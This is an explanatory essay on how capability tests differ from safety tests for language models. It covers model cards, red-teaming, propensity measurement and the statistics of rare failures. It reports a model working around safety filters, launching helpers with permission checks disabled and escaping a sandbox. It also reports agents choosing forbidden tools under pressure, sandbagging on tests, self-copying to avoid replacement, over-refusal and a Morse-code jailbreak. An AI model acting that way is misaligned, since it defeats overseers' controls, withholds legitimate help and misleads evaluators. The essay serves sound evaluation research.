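# Capability tests and safety tests for language models: why they differ and what follows

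## How language models are tested and reported at release

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous body of text, that writes text piece by piece. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. People use these models to answer questions and to write, and increasingly as agents, which operate a computer, run code and pursue a task over many steps with little supervision.

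A developer that releases a new model claims that it can do more than the last one and that it is safe to release, meaning that neither the people who use it nor the model acting by itself is likely to cause serious harm. The developer supports the claim about ability with scores, and the claim about safety with a looser mixture of scores, expert opinions, reports of odd behaviour, and an overall judgement of the evidence. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 is a useful example because the company documented the steps at length.

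### Training and the capability tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes two stages of training. The company first pretrained the model on text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text written by other models). It then used post-training to turn the raw model into an assistant whose conduct is meant to match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of values. During training, the company saved copies of the model, called snapshots, and tested several of them to see trends before the final version existed.

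One of these copies was a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces harm. It can be part of the model, such as training to refuse certain requests, or separate from it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous exchanges. Testers want a version without safeguards because a model that refuses a question about viruses scores nothing on it, however much virology it has learned. Anthropic found that refusals could lower scores on some of its biology tests, and it took several of the scores from the helpful-only version.

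Anthropic released the finished model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to vetted people and organisations. In the previous version, Fable 5, the safeguards sent certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate scientific work could also go to the weaker model.

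Anthropic used benchmarks to measure what the model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, meant for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defines benchmarks as standardised tests whose results people can compare across models and over time. The capability chapter of the Fable 5.1 card reports benchmark results in software engineering, mathematics, computer use, legal and office work, medicine and many other areas. Anthropic mostly did not test competitors' models itself but took their scores from the competitors' publications or from public leaderboards.

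Scores on a test are comparable only when everyone runs it by the same rule. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case in which changing the rule changed the result. OpenAI gave two of its models, o1 and o3, a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. Asked to pick the single right answer from a list, both models scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later asked the same models to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

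Capture the flag, a kind of task security specialists use, is very well suited to benchmarks. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the format. Testers hide a "flag" somewhere in a target computer system, give the model a set of tools and leave it to find the flag. A program then checks whether the model found it. After a few dozen such tasks, the model has a percentage score that anyone can compare with another model's.

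### The safety tests

Some safety tests measure an ability, just as capability tests do. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an updated form of SecureBio's virology test, and the model scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. On two longer tasks about the steps involved in acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, a little over the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. These tests count as safety evidence because the ability they measure could help somebody build a weapon.

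In red-teaming, people or programs play the adversary and search for failures. In a typical task from the same set of biological and chemical tests, a specialist in a field such as chemical defence tries to develop a scenario for a catastrophic attack with help from the helpful-only version. The specialist then rates the model's contribution from 0, meaning nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, meaning rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. Two of the chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2.

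The flag task and the red-team task both produce a number, but rerunning the flag task applies the same check to the same question. If a fourth chemist joined the red-team task, nobody could predict the rating, because it would depend on what that chemist thought to ask and already knew. The AI Security Institute notes that red-teamers usually test each scenario only once, since the work takes so much human effort.

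Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five teams of biologists with doctorates and language model specialists had 16 hours to plan crop resistance against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams included experts in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell which teams had these experts, and the best team without them beat one of the teams with them on every measure. This suggests that the model makes up for a good deal of missing expertise, though five teams provide only weak evidence.

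Other checks covered how the model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything dangerous. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also monitored use inside the company and found that in rare cases, under 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, the model worked around a safety filter or started helper agents with the permission checks switched off. During outside testing, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

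A safety test can give a clear score and still be inconclusive. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic reasonably classed the result as inconclusive, because models now score near the top of the test and its targets are simulated people.

### Outside testers

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. Government institutes run some of the others: the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). There are also small independent evaluators, which tend to specialise. METR measures how much work, including AI research, a model can do by itself. Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden aims, Transluce builds tools for examining what models do and why, and SecureBio covers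 biology.

METR tested Mythos 5.1, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remains well below the company's human researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released the same month, has sections on alignment tests by the UK institute and by Apollo. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

Outside testers work to tight schedules. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access to OpenAI's next flagship model on 26 October, sent its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. SecureBio found that, with the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. In response, OpenAI supplied a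 new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so the public would probably not have noticed the gap, but one of the two layers of protection, the model's own refusals, had been nearly absent.

Eighteen days from access to final report is enough for automated tests. The AI Security Institute estimates that a round of them takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, while full expert red-teaming and studies with human participants can take several weeks. Automated test results are therefore the most likely to be ready before a launch. Before it was renamed, the Institute wrote that the science was too young for outside tests to certify any system as safe.

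### The decision to release

The large developers use frontier safety frameworks to decide from test results whether to release a model. A framework is a published policy that sets out which safeguards the developer will apply for each dangerous capability. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed six, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In each, the developer names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make the risk intolerable without sufficient safeguards. The developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but must add more safeguards.

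Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had passed and applied the matching protections, including real-time filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways round them, and security against theft of the weights. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that take real expertise to catch. These reasons largely match what the red-teamers had described. Anthropic also raised its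 rating of the risk that the model might itself act against its makers' intentions and cause a catastrophe. The rating went from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

OpenAI grades its models by named levels of capability. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement and for biology and chemistry, but still released it.

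*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November release by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), calls such assessments "a function of vibes". In his account, the company gathers a great deal of data, the numbers go up somewhat from the last model, and the company then decides whether they have gone up enough. He thinks most of the decisions turn out well, and he agrees with the one on CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to make clear what higher number in biology would have changed that decision.

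### The model card and the launch announcement

The developer sets all this out in a model card, which some companies call a system card or a model report. The format comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed "short (one to two page) records" to accompany a trained model, as a datasheet accompanies an electronic component. Mitchell and colleagues were worried about systems whose errors mostly affected particular groups. They cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student whose face commercial recognition systems had failed to detect. She and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted model cards to report results separately for each group, together with the model's intended uses, the uses it was unfit for and the data behind the tests. They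 supplied two sample cards, one for a detector of smiles in photographs and one for a detector of toxic comments.

A model card for a smile detector can fit on a page or two because the model has one job. Cards for general-purpose models have grown much longer because nobody can list all the uses of such a model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5, in June 2026, ran to 319 pages. The purpose of the cards has also shifted. Mitchell and colleagues wrote partly for readers deciding whether a model suits a particular use, whereas a present-day card is closer to a written case for releasing the model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has the threshold assessments near the front and the capability benchmarks at page 166. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a similar order, from a safety overview through training and the assessment under the company's framework to safeguards and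 possible threats. Reed and colleagues add that outside experts can use these documents to check the developer's methods.

Launch announcements reverse this order. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* starts with professional work, computer use and efficiency, and puts "Safety and alignment" second to last, just before the prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts the same heading in the same position, and starts with software migrations, open problems in the physics of black holes, faster output and a lower price. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's, added a chart, and left the full account to the card. For Fable 5.1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered the gains in coding and office work, a 75% cut in the cost of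 reusing material the model has already processed, and new safeguards for business customers.

Someone choosing between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can compare their benchmark scores, with some care over the settings, and see which model does better at which tasks. The safety ratings can't be compared this way, because Anthropic's "low" grades a remaining risk and OpenAI's "High" grades an ability. Each company designed its own scale and rated its own model on it. Most safety evidence doesn't come as comparable scores, even though it concerns the same model as the benchmarks and much of it comes from the same few weeks of testing.

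## Capability, propensity and safety as things to measure

The virology questions that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 measured what the model can do, and the automated audit measured what it tends to do. Both count as safety evidence, but neither measures safety itself, which also depends on the filters around the model, the people who use it and what they connect it to.

### Capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid crediting the model with a will. They mean only that the best explanation of the output is that the model was doing this task and not some other.

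They offer a practical check for this. Suppose a model gives 57 as the sum of 23 and 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester changes 23 to 24 and stay the same when the tester rewords the question. A model told to answer 57 to everything, or one that has memorised the answer from its training data, also gets the original sum right but fails the check.

The full definition requires only that the model reliably succeeds when it tries under some set of background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt, the tools and the method of picking each next word. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery doesn't lose the ability in a badly lit room, and a model that fails with one prompt but succeeds with a better one had the ability all along. Testers therefore spend effort on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts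 to bring out a model's full ability. Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison gives each model the set-up that suits it best, rather than the same set-up for all.

### Propensity, and why safety is something else

A propensity is what a model tends to do. A model may be able to teach someone to make a biological weapon and still refrain from doing so, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. Testing a model in one favourable set-up is enough to establish an ability but not a tendency, because a tendency concerns the whole range of conditions in which people use the model.

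Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young follow common usage in defining safety as not posing relevant dangers. They tie safety to outcomes rather than outputs, because whether a text does damage depends on how it is used. Code that is harmless on a screen could be ruinous if run on a hospital's server. Safety therefore depends on the model together with its safeguards, users and setting.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show that risk depends on who can use a model as well as on what it can do. They are the same model with the same capabilities, yet Anthropic needs one safety argument for public access and another for access by vetted specialists. If Anthropic opened Mythos to everyone, the risk would change even though its capability scores would stay the same.

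Users also matter because, as Harding and Sharadin note, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model couldn't create it alone. The setting includes the developer's own company. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that Dawn Song, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others drafted for a conference of more than 100 participants, gives the example of a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its system. The resulting risk depends partly on whether staff have a way to raise the matter with senior management.

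An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast two ways of finding out whether a model would copy itself to avoid replacement. In a questionnaire, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly make a copy of itself, and it is asked whether it would. An agent in the same company would instead receive a chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a file listing and a cheerful email about the new version, with no question to answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that answers to the questionnaire predict what the agent would do, though they acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

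### Three kinds of safety test

Developers use what they call safety evaluations to test three different things: whether a model has an ability that could cause severe harm, whether it tends to behave badly, and whether its safeguards hold.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures ability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that Code World Model, Meta's open model for writing code, performed roughly level with human experts on SecureBio's virology test. The experts scored 22%, and Qwen3-Coder, a rival open model, scored 25.7%. Nothing in the test is specific to safety, and a company selling a model to vaccine researchers might well advertise a high score.

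*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes dangerous abilities in its account of capability evaluation. It cites earlier work showing that developers and regulators use such evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while businesses use them to decide whether it can take over a task. The same test can inform both decisions. The safety half of a model card therefore contains measurements of ability as well as measurements of other things. The Code World Model report separates the two within that half, with the virology scores in one place and a section headed "Propensities" in another.

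A propensity evaluation tries to measure what a model tends to do separately from what it is able to do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains nearly 6,000 simulated tasks in which an agent can reach its goal with either of two tools. The agent is told that both tools would work and is warned not to use one of them, with the harmful consequences spelled out. The permitted tool then keeps returning errors, and the testers add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money. Since the model is able to use either tool, its choice reflects its tendency rather than its skill. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% on a score that aggregates how often a model picks the forbidden tool.

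A safeguard evaluation tests whether protective measures work when somebody tries to get past them. SecureBio ran one when it checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra would refuse dangerous requests. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions an older failure that researchers found only after release, in which a system gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

A single event can provide evidence about capability, propensity and safety. When Mythos 5.1 broke out of its sandbox during outside testing, the escape showed that the model could exploit a flaw in the sandbox, that it was inclined to do so, and that the sandbox was weaker than its builders thought.

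### Safeguards off and safeguards on

A model with its safeguards on may score zero because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. This is why Anthropic took some of its biology scores from the helpful-only version.

Harding and Sharadin use their definition to explain the ambiguity. Refusal training, they argue, mostly leaves a model's abilities alone and changes how often it tries to use them. It alters the model very little compared with earlier training, a modest amount of further training undoes it, and a suitable prompt can get round it. A dangerous-capability test measures what the model can do for someone who gets round refusal training or steals the weights, so testers want a version that always tries. This helpful-only version is strictly a different model from the one on sale, but on Harding and Sharadin's account its scores still count, because an ability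 that appears after a little retraining was probably there before.

To measure what a member of the public could obtain from a model, testers have to leave its safeguards on. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model would keep its general ability, but the deployed product would lack it, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still breakable although nobody can break it at the moment. Real filters let some harmful outputs through, so testers measure how much. They can also remove one layer of safeguards at a time, as SecureBio did when it switched off OpenAI's external filters to test the model's own refusals.

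A propensity test needs the model with its release training intact, because refusal training helps shape the tendency being measured. It makes sense to leave the external filters off, since they would hide the behaviour the testers want to see.

The definition is harder to defend if refusal training ever works perfectly. Suppose that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it could no longer do it. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest counting only what the model could bring about through some action it is likely to take. The problem hardly matters in practice for a model on a company's servers, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can restore the ability if they can afford to retrain it.

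### A rising curve and a hill

The difference between capability and propensity has a mathematical form. Exam designers use item response theory, which predicts whether a person will get a question right from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The usual formula is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where P is the probability of success, θ is the ability, b is the difficulty and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. More ability never lowers it.

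*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this last property does not hold for propensities. Its example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance of $30 is worth the most on average, but a very cautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so too much caution and too little both lead to a mistake.

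They therefore give each task a band of acceptable propensity, with a lower edge l and an upper edge u. Multiplying a curve that rises at l by a curve that falls at u produces a hill:

P = σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

This simple version has a flaw. With a = 1, a model exactly in the middle of the band from −2 to 4 succeeds with probability 0.91, but in the middle of the narrower band from 0 to 1 the figure is only 0.39. A narrow band should make the right position harder to hit, and no less successful once the model is there. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight fondness for red spoils the choice, but a model without that fondness should choose correctly every time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues fix this by making the slopes steeper for narrow bands and dividing by the height of the peak:

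P = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here r = (u − l)/2 is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is the adjusted slope. For the band from −2 to 4 with a = 1, r is 3 and a′ is about 1.40. The table compares this task with an ordinary capability task of difficulty −2.

| Model's position θ | Capability task, b = −2 | Propensity task, band −2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
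| −2 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.20 |

The columns nearly agree up to the middle of the band, then diverge. At θ = 5 the capable model is almost certain to succeed, while the model with too much of the propensity fails four times in five. If the upper edge of the band goes to infinity, the hill-shaped curve becomes the rising curve, so the capability formula is a special case of the propensity formula.

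A task's band of acceptable leanings needs to be described by both edges, because two opposite kinds of task can share a midpoint of 0. A hiring decision may require exact neutrality, so its band runs from 0 to 0. A model can get a sum in arithmetic right whatever its leanings, so the band for that task has no limits.

Developers can assume that a higher score is better on benchmarks, but not for many propensities, which can be too strong as well as too weak. For some propensities, such as reluctance to help with nerve gas, no level is too high, so higher is still better.

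### What the measurements have found so far

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the formula on twelve language models, all now superseded. Ten were open models from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek's distilled models), and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They measured four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and ultracrepidarianism. Ultracrepidarianism is the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about, and the other end of its scale is excessive reserve.

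For each propensity, the researchers prepared about 350 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that lack of ability would seldom decide the answer. Another model, GPT-4.1, assigned each question its band using a written scale from −3 to +3. The researchers then ran every model with standing instructions that pushed it to each of the seven levels in turn, and once without any such instructions. They estimated θ as the value that made the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

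In 37 of the 48 pairings of model and propensity, the estimate followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. For extraversion, only four of the twelve models reached that level. Without instructions, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, a strong inclination to take risks, while DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B scored 0.95, which leans towards caution.

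A measurement is more convincing if it predicts something new, so the team also trained a classifier to forecast which questions a model would get right. The test set had 360 questions about short texts, and a model had to decline the half that the text did not answer. The classifier averaged between 0.67 and 0.69 when it used only the abilities each question demanded, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding each question's band for ultracrepidarianism raised this to between 0.69 and 0.70. On six existing benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind, the extra information made no significant difference to forecasts within benchmarks the classifier had already seen. It improved forecasts for an unseen benchmark by 0.019, with gains for ten of the twelve models.

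The gain is real but small. In multiple-choice exams, the ability a question requires already provides most of the predictive information, and explicitly telling a model to love risk is a crude way to shift a propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks and in social situations, but they have not yet tested this.

Some of the same researchers have since widened the list. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in October, provides scales and questions for 28 propensities in five groups: survival (attitudes to risk and delay), needs, personality, influence and values. Like the earlier work, it treats too much of a virtue as a fault. In one example for cooperativeness, two partners should process 50 files each, and the over-cooperative choice is to take on 90 and risk a crash.

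GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and a later OpenAI model judged the bands without seeing the intended ones. The judged band matched the intended one exactly on 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both edges on 83.2%. Exact agreement ranged from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy. These figures show that two language models apply the scales in broadly the same way, but not that the scales measure the traits they are named after. Romero and colleagues say that no ground truth exists for the right bands, and they have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's propensities. Each question detects either an excess or a deficiency, not both, so a tester must combine many questions to see the full hill.

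### Hard cases

Over-refusal fits the hill well. A nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the model declines because the question mentions overdose. The model knows the answer but is too cautious, so the failure is one of propensity, on the far side of the band. A benchmark would record the refusal as a wrong answer and so understate the model's ability. A safety test that counted only harmful replies would record it as a success, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The right amount of caution also varies by question, which is a reason to give each task its own band instead of quoting one refusal rate for the model.

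Honesty is harder to classify as a capability or a propensity. The Code World Model report treats a lapse in honesty as an output that contradicts what the model has learned. On that definition, a tester must first establish that the model knows the truth, which is a capability test, and then see whether it says otherwise. Without the first step, the tester can't tell whether a false answer reflects a lack of ability or a propensity. Bluffing falls between the two. A model that answers confidently about a subject it doesn't understand may be inclined to overreach, or it may be bad at telling what it knows from what it doesn't, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues count as an ability. Better training in that skill would make the model more honest in practice without changing its inclinations.

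A model can also be harmful because it is incompetent. An agent that accidentally deletes the payroll while tidying a company's files has no bad tendency and no dangerous capability in the usual sense. More ability would make this agent safer, whereas more ability on a test of weapons knowledge suggests more danger. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its higher biological threshold partly because the model made mistakes that take expertise to catch. Those mistakes are reassuring if the user is planning an attack but alarming if the user is a hospital pharmacist, so what a capability score implies about safety depends on how the model is used.

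### The trouble with averages

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe each model's propensity with a single number, its typical position on a scale, but safety often depends on untypical behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young remark that a few departures from good conduct can weigh heavily in judging a model's overall propensity to be safe. The formula used by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues does not capture this well. It gives a success probability of exactly 1 at the centre of the band, which implies that a model in the ideal position never fails. The lapses that Anthropic found when it monitored Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than one output in ten thousand, and a model like that could be at the centre of every band and still do what its developer most fears.

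An average also depends on which situations the testers chose. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names and kept the warnings unchanged, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Neither figure is the model's true propensity. Reporting both is more useful than averaging them, because together they show that the model reacted more to the tools' names than to their consequences, which is a problem a developer can work on.

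Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that two numbers might describe a model better than one. Reporting a measure of spread alongside the typical position would distinguish a steady model from an erratic one with the same average. But the spread would still be estimated from a few hundred questions, and a failure that occurs once in ten thousand uses will most likely not show up in so few.

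## Why a safety claim needs more evidence than a capability claim

A failure that occurs once in ten thousand uses hardly affects a claim that a model can solve a problem, because the model solved it the other 9,999 times. The same failure may disprove a claim that the model is safe, because that claim covers everything the model does after release.

The argument has four steps:

1. One success shows that a model has an ability.
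2. A failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may not have brought it out.
3. The claim that a model will not cause serious harm covers every input and setting it will meet, and testers can try only some of them.
4. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no matching upper bound on the harm it could cause.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out an early version of this argument. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

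### One success is enough

If an agent breaks into a test server once, it can break into servers of that kind, however often it fails. Testers therefore need only a few attempts to learn the most a model can do. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. Running only a handful of long tasks also lets a person step in when the agent meets a CAPTCHA or a crashed server, which is impractical with hundreds of tasks.

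Success on a test is evidence only about tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but real attacks aren't drawn from that set. A benchmark can even overstate ability, because developers can train a model on any task defined precisely enough to score automatically.

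A short test can show that a model is unsafe as easily as it can show that a model has a capability, because one dangerous answer proves that a safeguard can fail. The result is hard to interpret only when the test finds no dangerous answers.

### A failed test may be a weak test

Barnett and Thiergart's main example concerns buffer overflows, flaws that let data spill past the memory a program sets aside for it. In the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, the older model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of these flaws. Another team, Project Naptime, then put the same model in a better scaffold, where it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

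A longer test would not have corrected the 5%. More questions reduce the error that comes from luck in choosing questions, but they do nothing about a poor set-up, so a million questions could have produced a very precise 5%. The error from weak elicitation also has a direction. Testers usually try several set-ups and keep the best, and apart from luck,

best score over the set-ups tried ≤ best score over all possible set-ups

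Apart from luck, the measured ability can only be too low. The best of many noisy scores is probably a lucky one, which raises the measured ability slightly, but testers can correct for this by running the winning set-up again on new questions. They have no similar way to correct for a better set-up that nobody thought of.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how test scores change with the amount of computing a model may use on a task. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, raised the usual limits on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though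 on only 12 problems. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the test did not show the most they could do.

Scores on other benchmarks hardly rose with larger budgets. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, added 0.3 points, and a far larger increase on HealthBench, a medical test, also added 0.3. This is some evidence of a real limit, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that different tools might still raise the scores. They also found that newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may underestimate each generation by more than the last.

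*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) replies to Barnett and Thiergart by suggesting that every result be treated as a lower bound, with a safety margin above it. This is sensible, but nobody knows how wide the margin should be, because the gain from extra effort varies. It was 0.3 points on HealthBench and 66 points on the buffer overflows.

Testing for misuse has a natural limit, which is the effort a motivated attacker would make. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets this as the target, though it concedes that there is no clear point at which to stop. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle outdo attackers, since testers can use versions of a model without safety training and retrain them. An attacker who steals the weights can do the same. If a model still performs poorly after testers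 have made a serious effort, the result is therefore evidence against misuse by amateurs, but weaker evidence against misuse by a state.

The limit disappears if the worry is the model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester found, or deliberately do badly when it recognises a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model that detects every distinction its tester detects can imitate a less able model exactly. Trying harder to draw out the hidden ability doesn't solve this, but a tester able to detect more distinctions might. The theorem doesn't show how often such concealment happens.

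Tests of today's model provide even less evidence about the next one. Developers hope that milder abilities will appear before dangerous ones and serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that both could appear at once, or so close together that the dangerous ability appears between two rounds of testing.

### How many clean tests a safety claim takes

Developers usually claim that a model's serious failures will be rare enough to accept, not that it will never fail. Supporting even this weaker claim about the failure rate takes far more tests than measuring a benchmark score.

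Suppose a model gets 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions. The 95% interval, the usual range for the error due to luck, is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 points either way. That is precise enough to separate this model from one that scores 70%.

Now suppose a safety test has n prompts and the model handles all of them well. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

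p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A service with 10 million conversations a day could then have up to 10,000 failures daily. The true number might be zero, but the tests don't establish that.

| What the testers want to show | What they need |
|---|---|
| The model can do a task | One success |
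| The model's score is 80%, give or take 3.5 points | 500 questions |
| The failure rate is below 0.1% | About 3,000 clean tests |
| The failure rate is below one in a million | About 3 million clean tests |
| There will be fewer than one failure a day, on average, in 10 million conversations | About 30 million clean tests |

The last row follows a general pattern. To show that a given number of uses will produce less than one expected failure, testers need about three times that many tests without a failure. A company that serves 10 million conversations a day can run 3 million test prompts, but it is much harder to find that many prompts that resemble real use and to judge every answer correctly.

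### Repeated attempts

A failure rate of 0.1% means that a model behaves well 99.9% of the time, which would look excellent in a model card. But an attacker who fails can try again. With 1,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how harmful answers build up over repeated attempts. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' training. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness in the choice of words, 74% produced at least one. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

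Part of this rise may come from errors by the automatic judge that labelled answers harmful. By the same arithmetic as before, a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one for 63% of the requests. The models are also far smaller than those the leading companies sell, so the percentages don't apply to Claude or GPT. Even so, testers could learn little from a single answer per request about what a persistent user could obtain.

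### Ceilings and floors

Repetition matters for ordinary abilities too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on things most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change details such as the names or the layout. The team kept only prompts that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, and only families in which at least three out of four people had solved the original.

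Every model answered every prompt six times. From these answers, the team calculated the probability that at least one of four tries would be right, and the probability that all four would be. If c of the six answers are correct, these are

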